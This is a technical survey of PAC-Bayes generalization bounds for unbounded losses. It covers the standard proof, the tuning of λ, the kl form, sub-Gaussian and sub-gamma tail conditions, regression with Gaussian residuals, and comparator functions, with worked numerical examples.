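# PAC-Bayes bounds for unbounded losses

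## How a PAC-Bayes bound works and where the loss range enters

A PAC-Bayes bound is a high-probability upper limit on the average loss of a randomised predictor on new data. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which describes a guarantee that may fail with a small probability δ. "Bayes" refers to two probability distributions over the candidate predictors: a prior, which the analyst fixes before seeing the data, and a posterior, which may depend on the data in any way. The bound is the average loss on the training data plus a penalty that grows as the posterior moves away from the prior and shrinks as the sample grows.

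Shawe-Taylor and Williamson published a forerunner of PAC-Bayes bounds in 1997. David McAllester proved a PAC-Bayes bound for countable classes of predictors in 1998, and *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging* (McAllester, 1999) gave one for general classes. These bounds were attractive because the prior could carry domain knowledge, as in Bayesian statistics, while the guarantee held even if the prior was poor.

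These early theorems, and most later ones, require every loss to lie in a fixed interval, usually [0,1]. Classification error meets this requirement, but it is a serious restriction for squared error or money lost, which may have no upper bound. To see what could replace the requirement, we need to know how the proof uses it.

### The setting

A learner has a set of hypotheses h and n independent samples Z₁, …, Zₙ from one unknown distribution. The loss ℓ(h,z) ≥ 0 measures how badly h performs on the point z. The risk R(h) is the expected loss of h on a new point, and the empirical risk R̂(h) is its average loss on the n samples. For a distribution Q over hypotheses, R(Q) and R̂(Q) are the averages of R(h) and R̂(h) when h is drawn from Q.

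A spam filter might have 1,000 candidate rules and a loss of 1 for each misfiled message. The prior P gives every rule probability 1/1,000. After checking the rules against n labelled messages, the operator keeps the 20 with the fewest errors, and the filter picks one of these at random for each incoming message. The posterior Q is uniform on those 20 rules, and R(Q) is the filter's long-run error rate. A PAC-Bayes bound allows Q to be chosen this way, without Bayes' theorem.

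The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far Q has moved from P:

KL(Q‖P) = E_{h∼Q}[ln (dQ/dP)(h)],

where dQ/dP is the ratio of the two probabilities, or of the two densities if the hypotheses form a continuum. It is zero only when Q = P, and infinite when Q puts weight on hypotheses that P rules out. For the filter it equals ln(1,000/20) ≈ 3.9, and it would be ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 had the operator kept a single rule. More generally, confining the prior to a region of prior probability m costs ln(1/m), so a divergence of 20 corresponds to singling out about one part in 485 million.

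Bounds need a penalty when the rule is selected using the sample. For one rule chosen in advance, with losses in [0,C], Hoeffding's inequality limits the excess of risk over empirical risk on a sample of size n to C√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), with probability at least 1 − δ. If the rule is instead the best of M on the sample, it probably did well partly by luck. The union bound accounts for this by adding up the failure probabilities of all M rules, which replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(M/δ). *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) gives an example with 100 classifiers, 1,000 samples, a best empirical error of 0.26 and δ = 0.05, where the bound on the risk is 0.322. This union bound doesn't work for infinitely many rules, and PAC-Bayes bounds extend it by replacing ln M with KL(Q‖P).

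The same tutorial applies the formula to a small binary neural network with 1,000,100 weights, each +1 or −1, which gives 2^1,000,100 possible settings. With 10,000 samples and zero training error, the formula gives an upper limit of about 5.9 on the error rate (Alquier prints 13.58, which the formula does not yield). Either number is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1, and such a bound is usually called "vacuous".

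A standard PAC-Bayes bound limits R(Q), the risk averaged over hypotheses drawn from Q. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024) point out in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* that this guarantee is less specific than one for the hypothesis the algorithm actually returns. Alquier gives a variant for a single draw h from Q, with ln (dQ/dP)(h) in place of the KL term. If the loss is convex in the prediction, the standard bound also covers the predictor that averages predictions over Q.

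### The proof

What makes R(Q) − R̂(Q) awkward is that Q depends on the sample. The proof gets round this by moving the calculation from Q to P, which does not. The tool is the change-of-measure inequality of Donsker and Varadhan. For a function φ of the hypothesis, and for every Q,

E_{h∼Q}[φ(h)] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_{h∼P}[exp φ(h)].

To prove it, let P_φ be the prior reweighted in proportion to exp φ(h). Writing out the definition of the divergence gives

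KL(Q‖P_φ) = KL(Q‖P) − E_{h∼Q}[φ(h)] + ln E_{h∼P}[exp φ(h)],

and a KL divergence is never negative. That is the whole argument.

Now choose a number λ > 0 and set φ(h) = λ(R(h) − R̂(h)). The inequality becomes

λ(R(Q) − R̂(Q)) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln W, with W = E_{h∼P}[exp(λ(R(h) − R̂(h)))].

W depends on the sample but not on Q, so a bound on W applies to every posterior at once, including one the analyst chooses after seeing the data.

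Alquier states the change-of-measure formula for bounded φ, but an unbounded loss does not generally give a bounded φ. Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*, avoid this condition by rewriting the expectation under P as an expectation under Q with the density ratio inside, then applying Jensen's inequality. They need only that the resulting exponential moment is finite. Their theorem holds for one rule for turning samples into posteriors, fixed in advance, whereas the usual statement holds for all Q simultaneously.

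W is a positive random quantity, so Markov's inequality applies: the probability that W exceeds its own expectation by a factor of 1/δ or more is at most δ. (Ville's inequality can do this job for all sample sizes together.) Writing E_S for the expectation over the sample, and B for KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ), one obtains with probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q,

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + (B + ln E_S[W])/λ.

Next comes the step that needs a prior chosen without the data. E_S[W] is an expectation over samples of an expectation over P. Because P is the same whatever the sample, the two may change places:

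E_S[W] = E_{h∼P} E_S[exp(λ(R(h) − R̂(h)))].

On the right, the inner expectation concerns a single h that does not depend on the sample. Its empirical risk is an average of n independent terms, so standard inequalities apply. If the analyst had tuned P on the same data, exchanging the expectations would not be valid. Rivasplata and colleagues show that priors can still depend on the data, but each such prior requires its own argument for the exponential moment.

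Independence also splits the inner expectation into a product of n equal factors:

E_S[exp(λ(R(h) − R̂(h)))] = (E_Z[exp((λ/n)(R(h) − ℓ(h,Z)))])ⁿ.

So far the size of the loss has played no part. It enters now, through Hoeffding's lemma: if X lies in an interval of length C, then for every t

E[exp(t(X − E[X]))] ≤ exp(t²C²/8).

The 8 comes from a bound on variance. The second derivative in t of the logarithm of the left side is the variance of X under a reweighted distribution on the same interval. Any distribution on an interval of length C has variance at most C²/4, which is reached when each endpoint has probability 1/2. Integrating twice from t = 0 adds a factor of 1/2, which turns the 4 into an 8.

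With X = −ℓ(h,Z) and t = λ/n, each factor is at most exp(λ²C²/(8n²)), and the product of n factors is at most exp(λ²C²/(8n)). This holds for every h, hence also on average over P. Dividing the logarithm by λ gives the basic bound, which Alquier credits to Olivier Catoni. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q at once,

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + B/λ + λC²/(8n).

### Choosing λ

A larger λ shrinks B/λ and inflates λC²/(8n). The sum is smallest where the two are equal, at λ = √(8nB)/C, and its value there is

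C√(B/(2n)).

A λ that is twice or half the best value widens the gap between the bound and the empirical risk by 25 per cent. A λ that is ten times too large or too small makes the gap about five times as wide.

The proof does not cover computing Q first and then plugging in the best λ, because that λ depends on the data through B, which contains KL(Q‖P). Markov's inequality was applied to one W, and W contains λ, so each value of λ has its own set of samples, with probability up to δ, on which the bound can fail. If an analyst tries a hundred values and reports the smallest limit, that limit is guaranteed only if the sample avoids all hundred sets, which together might have probability 100δ.

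Sometimes the analyst can calculate the ideal λ before seeing the data. If the prior is uniform on M hypotheses and the posterior will put all its mass on one of them, then KL(Q‖P) = ln M whatever the data. The analyst can also choose λ by guessing the divergence in advance, though a poor guess gives a wider bound. Otherwise, choosing λ requires an extra technique, and the simplest is a union bound over a short list of candidate values.

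λ matters for the predictor as well as for the certificate. For fixed λ, the posterior that minimises the right side of the basic bound is the Gibbs posterior, whose density relative to P is proportional to exp(−λR̂(h)). (This follows from the change-of-measure inequality, which holds with equality at P_φ.) A learner who trains by minimising the bound will therefore, as Alquier warns, get a worse predictor from a badly chosen λ, and not merely a worse number to report.

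### McAllester's bound and the kl form

For losses in [0,1] there are bounds with no λ to choose. In the version of McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q,

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + ln n + 2)/(2n − 1)).

Later writers quote this result with different constants. Alquier gives (5/2) ln n + 8 instead of the ln n + 2 above, and Rivasplata and colleagues give ln(n + 2).

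A tighter result, which began with Seeger and Langford, measures the gap between empirical and true risk differently. For two numbers q and r in [0,1], let

kl(q‖r) = q ln(q/r) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − r)),

the KL divergence between two biased coins. Maurer (2013), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, which other papers cite under the year 2004, proves that for n ≥ 8, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all Q,

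kl(R̂(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n.

To get an upper bound on the risk, one solves numerically for the largest r at which kl(R̂(Q)‖r) does not exceed the right-hand side of the inequality.

The proof runs along the same track with n·kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)) in place of λ(R(h) − R̂(h)). The multiplier n is fixed, so there is nothing to tune. What needs controlling is again an exponential moment, E_S[exp(n·kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)))], and the range [0,1] again does the work. Maurer shows by convexity that among all losses in [0,1] with a given mean, the moment is largest for a loss that takes only the values 0 and 1. For such a loss the mean cancels out, leaving a sum that depends on n alone:

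Σₖ (n choose k)(k/n)ᵏ(1 − k/n)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, with k running from 0 to n.

This sum is at least √n and, again for n ≥ 8, at most 2√n. The lower limit makes ln √n hard to remove. Maurer concludes that doing so, if possible at all, would take a completely different proof. He regards Markov's inequality as the loosest step of the argument.

Pinsker's inequality, 2(q − r)² ≤ kl(q‖r), converts the kl form into a square-root bound like McAllester's with better constants, but loses the kl form's main advantage, a tighter bound when the empirical risk is near zero. In that range, a small difference between q and r produces a large kl(q‖r), and at R̂(Q) = 0 the kl form's bound on the risk shrinks like 1/n, while the square-root bound shrinks like 1/√n.

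Suppose n = 10,000, KL(Q‖P) = 20, δ = 0.05 and C = 1. Then B ≈ 23.0, the best λ is about 1,356, and the basic bound adds 0.034 to the empirical risk. McAllester's version adds 0.041 (0.040 with the constants in Rivasplata and colleagues, 0.052 with those in Alquier). The amount the kl form adds depends on the empirical risk. The table gives the resulting upper limits on R(Q), assuming the analyst fixed λ at 1,356 in advance.

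| Empirical risk | Basic bound, λ fixed at 1,356 | McAllester's bound, 2003 constants | kl form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.034 | 0.041 | 0.003 |
| 0.02 | 0.054 | 0.061 | 0.032 |
| 0.10 | 0.134 | 0.141 | 0.124 |
| 0.50 | 0.534 | 0.541 | 0.538 |

The kl form is much tighter than the basic bound for accurate classifiers. At an empirical risk of one half it is slightly looser, because of its ln(2√n) term and because this comparison assumes that λ was guessed perfectly for the basic bound.

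### What happens as C grows

The width C√(B/(2n)) is proportional to C. If an ordinary error has a loss of about 1 but the worst possible outcome has a loss of 1,000, and everything else stays as above, the width is 34. For a predictor with an average training loss of 0.1, the bound then certifies that the risk is below 34.0. Bringing the width back to 0.034 requires C² times as many samples, which is a million times as many, or ten billion in total.

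The kl form gives a smaller limit. One divides all losses by C, applies the bound for [0,1], and multiplies the result by C. With C = 1000, an average training loss of 0.1 becomes 0.0001 after the division, and the certified limit is 3.3, roughly a tenth of 34. But this limit also eventually grows in proportion to C, and approaches 0.0028·C as C increases with the average training loss held fixed. The formulas use the largest possible loss, even if no sample had a loss near it.

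The meaning of "vacuous" also changes. If a loss can reach 1,000, a bound of 34 on the risk is not vacuous in the sense used for error rates, but it is little help to someone who wants to know whether the risk is nearer 0.1 or 1. If the loss has no maximum, any finite bound might count as informative, so anyone judging a bound has to say what prior knowledge it improves on.

Unbounded losses are common. Squared error in regression is unbounded whenever the target is. Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what happened, goes to infinity as that probability goes to zero. Harm in money or injuries may have a physical maximum, but that maximum is so far above the ordinary case that using it as C gives limits like those just computed, or worse. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues name healthcare, finance and autonomous driving as fields where machine learning already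 carries high stakes. They also criticize most attempts to extend McAllester's theory to unbounded losses. The problems they list include penalties that grow polynomially in 1/δ instead of logarithmically, terms that often fail to shrink as n grows, rates slower than McAllester's when the loss is bounded, and parameters that the analyst must fix before drawing the data.

With C infinite, λC²/(8n) is infinite for every λ, and the basic bound is empty. The rest of the proof is untouched. Change of measure, Markov's inequality and the exchange of expectations lead, for any loss with a finite exponential moment, to

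R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + (B + ln E_{h∼P} E_S[exp(λ(R(h) − R̂(h)))])/λ.

Rivasplata and colleagues stress this point and extend it to the other customary assumptions, a data-free prior and independent samples. Like a bounded loss, these serve only to control the exponential moment. Their example is the squared error of linear predictors whose inputs and labels may be unbounded. Under a Gaussian prior, the exponential moment in this example has an exact expression in terms of the eigenvalues of the true and sample covariance matrices. The resulting bound holds with probability one, but it contains the true eigenvalues, which cannot be computed from the data.

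The bound needs an upper limit on the exponential moment in terms of quantities the analyst knows or is willing to assume. A fixed range C gives such a limit through Hoeffding's lemma, and any other condition that gives one can replace the fixed range. A finite moment is not enough. For a nonnegative loss, exp(λ(R(h) − R̂(h))) never exceeds exp(λR(h)), however heavy the upper tail, because the loss enters the exponential with a minus sign, but this limit depends on R(h), the unknown quantity we are trying to bound.

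## Sub-Gaussian, sub-gamma and other light-tailed losses

Some unbounded losses are almost never far from their mean. For example, if a forecaster's errors are Gaussian, the squared error exceeds fifty times its average less than once in 500 billion draws. Light-tail assumptions put an upper bound on the loss's exponential moment, which replaces Hoeffding's lemma in the basic bound. But the analyst must then supply one or two constants that describe the tail, and these are often harder to know than the range of a bounded loss.

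### Two conditions on the tail

The proof needs an upper limit on E_Z[exp(t(R(h) − ℓ(h,Z)))] at t = λ/n, for each hypothesis h. Suppose the loss is sub-Gaussian with the same variance proxy σ² for every h, so that this moment is at most exp(t²σ²/2). Multiplying n such factors gives exp(λ²σ²/(2n)), and with probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q,

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + B/λ + λσ²/(2n).

The best λ is √(2nB)/σ, which gives the bound a width of √(2σ²B/n). A loss confined to an interval of length C has σ = C/2 by Hoeffding's lemma, so the width is C√(B/(2n)), as before. In the earlier example (n = 10,000, B ≈ 23.0), the width is 0.068 for a loss with σ = 1.

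The sub-gamma condition is weaker. It allows the logarithm of the moment to grow faster than t², up to t²v/(2(1 − ct)) for t between 0 and 1/c. The same steps give

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + B/λ + λv/(2(n − cλ)), for 0 < λ < n/c.

To minimise this, put u = λ/(n − cλ), which makes 1/λ equal to 1/(nu) + c/n. The terms after R̂(Q) become B/(nu) + uv/2 + cB/n, and the best u gives a width of

√(2vB/n) + cB/n.

With v = 1 in the same example, c = 1 adds only 0.002 to the 0.068. The two terms are equal at c ≈ 29, and for larger c the scale term exceeds the variance term.

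The general theorem behind both bounds leaves the exponential moment unevaluated. It grew out of Catoni's work, and later papers use the form given by Alquier, Ridgway and Chopin (2016). Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016) then derived sub-Gaussian and sub-gamma versions in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*. Catoni had already treated squared error with exponentially light tails in 2004, but only for regressors with bounded output.

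The loss enters the exponential moment with a minus sign, so the derivation uses only the loss's lower tail, which is mild when the loss is nonnegative. The upper tail matters for the reverse inequality, which bounds the risk from below. The lower tail can be a problem for losses that take negative values, such as the log loss of a probability density, which can be arbitrarily negative because a density can be arbitrarily large.

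A sub-Gaussian bound requires the user to know a valid σ. Since σ is never smaller than the standard deviation of the loss, the user must know an upper limit on the variance of the loss for every hypothesis in the class. If the loss has a known range of length C, the user can take σ = C/2, but then the sub-Gaussian bound is no better than the bound for bounded losses. A trusted physical model of the noise can also provide σ. Estimating σ from the sample offers no guarantee, because the sample variance may be small only because the sample missed the rare outcome that determines σ.

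### Setting λ to n, and the constant that stays

Germain and colleagues wanted to connect PAC-Bayes bounds with ordinary Bayesian inference, and this led them to λ = n. For the log loss, −ln p(y|x,h), the Gibbs posterior with λ = n is exactly the Bayesian posterior. At this posterior nR̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P) equals −ln Z, where Z is the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model gave to the whole sample before fitting. Writing s² for the variance factor, Germain and colleagues obtain

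R(Q) ≤ −(1/n) ln(Zδ) + s²/(2(1 − c)), for c < 1.

Among models with the same s and c, the one with the largest marginal likelihood therefore has the lowest bound. This gives a frequentist reason to choose models by marginal likelihood, as Bayesians commonly do.

The constant s²/(2(1 − c)) is the tail term λv/(2(n − cλ)) evaluated at λ = n, and it does not shrink as n grows. In the sub-Gaussian example with σ = 1, it is 0.5, more than seven times the width at the best λ.

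Setting λ = √n repairs this. Germain and colleagues show it for bounded losses, and the same substitution turns the sub-gamma width into

B/√n + v/(2(√n − c)),

which goes to zero. In the example with σ = 1 the width is 0.235. That is still more than three times the best possible, because √n takes no account of B or σ. The repair also weakens the link with Bayesian inference: the posterior that minimises the bound now uses the likelihood raised to the power 1/√n, so it learns far more slowly from the data.

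### Squared loss with Gaussian residuals

Squared loss shows what these constants look like in practice. Take a hypothesis h whose residuals are Gaussian with mean zero and variance v_h. (The subscript keeps this apart from the variance factor v.) Its loss has mean R(h) = v_h and variance 2v_h², and both exponential moments are explicit:

ln E_Z[exp(t(R(h) − ℓ(h,Z)))] = tv_h − ½ ln(1 + 2tv_h) ≤ t²v_h², for t ≥ 0,

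ln E_Z[exp(t(ℓ(h,Z) − R(h)))] = −tv_h − ½ ln(1 − 2tv_h) ≤ t²v_h²/(1 − 2v_h t), for 0 ≤ t < 1/(2v_h).

The lower tail is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy 2v_h², which equals the variance. The upper tail is sub-gamma with variance factor 2v_h² and scale 2v_h. If v_h = 1 for every hypothesis, the bounds in the running example put the risk at most 0.096 above the empirical risk and at most 0.101 below it.

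In linear regression v_h is not the same for every hypothesis. Let each hypothesis be a weight vector w in d dimensions that predicts w·x. Let the inputs be Gaussian with variance a in each coordinate, and let the labels be w*·x plus Gaussian noise of variance τ, for some true vector w*. Then

v_h = a‖w − w*‖² + τ,

and this has no upper limit as w ranges over the whole space. No single σ serves all hypotheses. But the bound does not strictly need one, since it only asks that the exponential moment be finite after averaging over the prior.

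Suppose the prior is Gaussian with mean zero and variance b in each coordinate. With the estimate t²v_h² above, the moment over n samples becomes exp(λ²v_h²/n). Its exponent grows like ‖w‖⁴, while the logarithm of the prior density falls only like ‖w‖², so the average of this exponential over the prior is infinite for every λ > 0 and every n.

Shalaeva, Fakhrizadeh Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Improved PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Linear Regression*, keep the exact expression instead:

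E_S[exp(λ(R(h) − R̂(h)))] = exp(λv_h)/(1 + 2λv_h/n)^{n/2}.

For large w this grows like exp(λa‖w‖²), up to a polynomial factor, so its integral under a Gaussian prior is finite as long as λ < 1/(2ab). Small values of λ therefore failed only because the estimate was crude.

Germain and colleagues had treated the same regression problem with λ = n, c = 2ab and c < 1. Their constant is

s²/(2(1 − c)) = (a(db + ‖w*‖²) + τ(1 − c))/(1 − c).

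This is at least a(db + ‖w*‖²) + τ, the average risk of a predictor drawn from the prior P. The resulting limit is vacuous as a certificate because it cannot fall below this average risk, which is achievable without data.

The derivation also has a gap. Germain and colleagues impose their tail conditions on an average over both Z and the prior, and then multiply n factors as though the n losses were independent. The losses are independent once h is given, but they share the same h. The theorem requires the prior average of an nth power, which is at least as large as the nth power of the average. In this regression problem, the prior average of the nth power is infinite at λ = n whenever n exceeds 1/(2ab). Imposing the condition at every h separately, as in the derivations above, avoids the problem. Shalaeva and colleagues restate the bound with the condition λ < 1/c, which allows λ = n only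 if the prior variance shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. Their restatement still has an extra term that never falls below the noise variance τ.

The exact expression does better, because its contribution goes to zero as n grows for a fixed λ below the ceiling. With a fixed Gaussian prior, the whole bound still cannot converge to the true risk, because B/λ stays above 2abB for any amount of data. This lower limit is 46 when a = b = 1 and B = 23. A prior variance of 0.01 reduces it to 0.46 if B stays the same, but a narrow prior usually increases the divergence. Shalaeva and colleagues say that the bound does converge for a well-chosen λ, but this requires a prior that lets λ grow with n, such as one confined to a bounded region. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Multivariate Linear Regression and Linear Autoencoders (2025)*, which studies regression with several outputs, also describes the earlier convergence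 analysis as informal.

Even the exact version leaves the user without a number. It contains w* and τ, which regression is supposed to estimate.

### Chernoff's inequality for posteriors

Sub-Gaussian and sub-gamma losses are two cases of one scheme. Let ψ(t) be any convex, smooth function with ψ(0) = ψ′(0) = 0 that satisfies, for every h and for t in some interval starting at 0,

ln E_Z[exp(t(R(h) − ℓ(h,Z)))] ≤ ψ(t).

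If t = λ/n is fixed in advance, the usual proof gives a width of (B/n + ψ(t))/t, which Banerjee and Montúfar published in 2021. To minimize this width over t, define the convex conjugate ψ*(x) as the largest value of tx − ψ(t) over t. Then ψ*(x) ≤ y exactly when x ≤ (y + ψ(t))/t for every t, so the smallest width is the inverse of ψ* at B/n. The inverse at y is √(2σ²y) for a sub-Gaussian loss and √(2vy) + cy for a sub-gamma loss.

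Chernoff's inequality is the classical result for one hypothesis fixed in advance. It limits R(h) − R̂(h) to the inverse of ψ* at ln(1/δ)/n. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, prove its PAC-Bayes counterpart: with probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q with KL(Q‖P) ≤ n,

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + (ψ*)⁻¹((KL(Q‖P) + ln(en/δ))/n).

The only addition to the bound for the best fixed λ is 1 + ln n in the numerator, which allows λ to depend on the data.

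### Choosing λ after seeing the data

Hellström and Durisi (2020) and Guedj and Pujol (2021) inserted the best λ into sub-Gaussian bounds without accounting for its dependence on the data. Banerjee and Montúfar pointed out the mistake, and Hellström and Durisi published a correction that relies on a property specific to sub-Gaussian variables. Methods that work for any ψ account for the dependence by enlarging the complexity term B.

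The oldest method is a union bound over a grid of m values of λ, which adds ln m to B. If the grid consists of the powers of e between 1 and n, the added term is about ln(1 + ln n). When the best λ lies inside this grid, it is within a factor √e of some grid point, which widens a sub-Gaussian bound by at most 13 per cent. The best λ can also lie outside the grid, as in the running example with σ = 1,000, where it is about 0.7 and the smallest grid point is 1. The analyst can rescale the grid when σ is known, but Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues object that for a general tail function one cannot be sure in advance where the best λ will fall.

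They divide the possible values of the divergence into bins instead. If KL(Q‖P) lies between k − 1 and k, they use the λ that would be best for a divergence of k, which can be computed before any data arrive. There are n bins, one for each k from 1 to n, so a union bound adds ln n to the divergence term, and rounding the divergence up adds at most 1 more. The guarantee doesn't cover posteriors with a divergence above n, but a bound for them would hardly shrink with n anyway.

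To avoid that cut-off, one can give bin k a failure probability of 6δ/(π²k²). These probabilities add up to δ over infinitely many bins, and the extra term in the bound becomes ln(eπ²(KL(Q‖P) + 1)²/6), which does not depend on n. Bins that grow by factors of e reduce the extra term to ln(2 + ln n), but the rounding then multiplies the divergence by up to e. At a divergence of 20, the net effect is to increase the width to 0.109.

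Casado, Pérez and colleagues (2024), in *PAC-Bayes-Chernoff bounds for unbounded losses*, do without bins. Let Λ_h(t) be the actual cumulant generating function of R(h) − ℓ(h,Z), and let Λ_h* be its conjugate. By Chernoff's inequality, the probability that nΛ_h*(R(h) − R̂(h)) reaches x or more is at most exp(−x). Hence for any m < n chosen in advance,

E_S[exp(mΛ_h*(R(h) − R̂(h)))] ≤ n/(n − m).

Applying change of measure and Markov's inequality to mΛ_h* costs ln(n/(n − m)) and divides by m where the other bounds divide by n. The optimisation over t already sits inside the conjugate, so the result holds for every t at once. Casado and colleagues set m = n − 1, which gives, for all Q and all t > 0,

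R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ))/(t(n − 1)) + E_{h∼Q}[Λ_h(t)]/t.

Their proof allows other choices of m, and some are better. With m = 0.95n, the logarithmic term drops from ln n to ln 20 ≈ 3.0, but the effective sample size is 5 per cent smaller.

The table compares these methods for a loss with σ = 1, again with n = 10,000, a divergence of 20 and δ = 0.05.

| How the analyst chooses λ | Added to B | Width |
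|---|---|---|
| Perfect guess in advance | 0 | 0.068 |
| Grid of powers of e from 1 to n | ln(1 + ln n) ≈ 2.3 | 0.078 |
| Bins of KL up to n | 1 + ln n ≈ 10.2 | 0.081 |
| Bins of KL without a cut-off | ln(eπ²(KL + 1)²/6) ≈ 7.6 | 0.078 |
| Conjugate method, m = n − 1 | ln n ≈ 9.2 | 0.080 |
| Conjugate method, m = 0.95n | ln 20 ≈ 3.0 | 0.074 |

The differences between these methods are small. An error in σ matters more because the width is proportional to σ. Underestimating σ by a fifth makes the width a fifth too small, and none of these methods can make up for that. The bins without a cut-off do relatively worse at larger divergences. At n = 10,000, the conjugate method with m = n − 1 gives a tighter bound than they do once the divergence exceeds about 46.

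### A separate constant for each hypothesis

The bound of Casado and colleagues has a further advantage. Its tail term is an average of Λ_h(t) over the posterior, whereas the older bounds take the worst case over all h or an exponential average over the prior. If the loss of h is sub-Gaussian with its own proxy σ(h)², optimising over t gives a width of

√(2E_{h∼Q}[σ(h)²](KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ))/(n − 1)).

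A hypothesis whose losses fluctuate a lot no longer makes the bound useless if the posterior gives it little weight. The new term also changes the optimal posterior, which for fixed t multiplies the Gibbs weights by exp(−(n − 1)Λ_h(t)), or by the same expression with an upper estimate of Λ_h. This posterior therefore penalises hypotheses with more variable losses, even if they fit the sample as well as others.

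This resolves the difficulty with Gaussian regression, where σ(h)² = 2R(h)². That quantity has a finite average under a Gaussian posterior, so λ has no upper limit. The width still contains the unknown risk, but if R(h) is nearly constant over Q, one can solve for it. In the running example, the risk is then at most 1.13 times the empirical risk. The user doesn't need a value for σ, because under the Gaussian assumption the mean of the squared loss determines its variance. If the residuals aren't Gaussian, the user needs another way to obtain the ratio between the two.

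For neural networks, Casado and colleagues derive σ(h) from the norm of the weights. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights has norm at most G, and a network with all-zero weights has the same loss on every input. Then the loss of a network with weights w stays within G‖w‖ of that constant, and Hoeffding's lemma gives σ(h) = G‖w‖. The user can compute ‖w‖ directly, but a usable G is hard to find for a deep network. Another of their bounds uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input instead of the weights. It assumes that Λ_h(t) is at most (K/2)t² times the expected squared norm of that gradient, for some constant K. This holds, for example, for certain log-concave data distributions, including the Gaussian.

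They tested how much the tails differ between models of one class. They trained three copies of a small version of the image classifier InceptionV3, with 1,814,106 weights, on the ten-class image collection CIFAR-10. One copy had no regularisation, one had a penalty on the squared weights, and one learned from randomly shuffled labels. A fourth copy had all its weights set to zero. Training used batches of 200 images and stopped after 30,000 steps, or earlier if the training loss fell below 0.005. They then used the test images to estimate the cumulant generating function of each model's log loss.

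| Measure | No regularisation | Weight penalty | Shuffled labels | Zero weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 10.0% |
| Test accuracy | 84.3% | 86.6% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Mean test loss | 0.65 | 0.49 | 5.52 | 2.30 |
| Variance of test loss | 3.58 | 2.21 | 12.6 | 0 |
| Length of weight vector | 304 | 200 | 311 | 0 |
| Mean squared input gradient | 839 | 519 | 4,112 | 0 |

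The three trained networks fit their training sets almost perfectly, but the variance of the test loss differs by a factor of 5.7 between the best and the worst. If these variances were used as σ(h)², a bound that covered the network with shuffled labels would be 2.4 times as wide as one tailored to the network with the weight penalty. The length of the weight vector predicts these differences poorly, since it is nearly the same for the unregularised network and the one with shuffled labels. The input gradient separates these two networks better, and the gradient condition held for the trained networks with K ≈ 0.005.

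These measurements support the idea that hypotheses need separate constants, but they do not provide a certificate. Casado and colleagues do not compute the value of any bound, and measuring three trained networks cannot show that a condition holds for every setting of 1.8 million weights. They also estimate the tails from test data, but a user with a large test set could estimate the risk directly from it, without a PAC-Bayes bound.

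### Is subtraction the best comparison?

All these bounds measure the gap between R(Q) and R̂(Q) by subtraction. For losses in [0,1] the kl form is tighter, which raises the question of which comparison is best for an unbounded loss. Hellström and Guedj (2023), in *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds*, answer it for a broad class of tail assumptions. Their analyst names, for each possible risk p, a reference distribution with mean p whose exponential moments are at least as large as those of any loss with risk p. For a convex comparator function Δ(q,p), the general bound is

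Δ(R̂(Q), R(Q)) ≤ (B + ln Υ)/n,

where Υ is the largest value, over all p, of E[exp(nΔ(X̄,p))], and X̄ is the mean of n draws from the reference distribution.

The best choice turns out to be the Cramér function Δ°(q,p), the largest value of tq − Ψ_p(t), where Ψ_p(t) is the logarithm of E[exp(tX)] for one draw X from the reference distribution. The reason is short. Any convex Δ is, at each p, the highest of the straight lines tq − g(t) that lie below it. For each such line, Υ is at least exp(n(Ψ_p(t) − g(t))). Rearranging gives

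Δ(q,p) − (ln Υ)/n ≤ Δ°(q,p).

A comparator Δ can therefore exceed the Cramér function only by an amount that the ln Υ term offsets. The bound with Δ thus allows every risk value that the bound with Δ° and Υ = 1 allows.

For bounds on averages over samples, the Cramér function is optimal because it gives a valid bound with Υ = 1. Nobody has proved that PAC-Bayes bounds are valid with Υ = 1, so Hellström and Guedj include a logarithmic term, one version of which is ln(π²(1 + min{nR̂(Q), KL(Q‖P)})²/3). When the reference distributions are Gaussian with a fixed variance σ², the Cramér function is (q − p)²/(2σ²). A different comparison function therefore cannot improve the familiar width √(2σ²B/n), except through the logarithmic term.

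For other reference distributions, a different comparison does give a tighter bound. For counts no more variable than a Poisson variable, the Cramér function is p − q + q ln(q/p). In the running example, the resulting upper bound on the risk is 0.0024 when the empirical risk is zero and 0.127 when it is 0.1. The bound has the same fast rate as the kl form for classification errors, even though the loss is unbounded. This requires assuming that events do not cluster, since clustering makes counts more variable than Poisson.

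Hellström and Guedj observe that the usual sub-gamma bounds require both parameters of a reference gamma distribution, and that knowing both already bounds the mean, which is the risk. They fix only the shape k and obtain the comparator k(q/p − 1 − ln(q/p)), which depends on the ratio of the two risks. Squared Gaussian residuals have a gamma distribution with k = 1/2 whatever their variance, so regression with Gaussian residuals is an example. However, the general theorem requires the comparator to be jointly convex in q and p to pass from single hypotheses to averages over Q, and this one is not. The bound is safe when R(h) is nearly constant over Q, but the argument does not cover a posterior that mixes hypotheses with very different risks.

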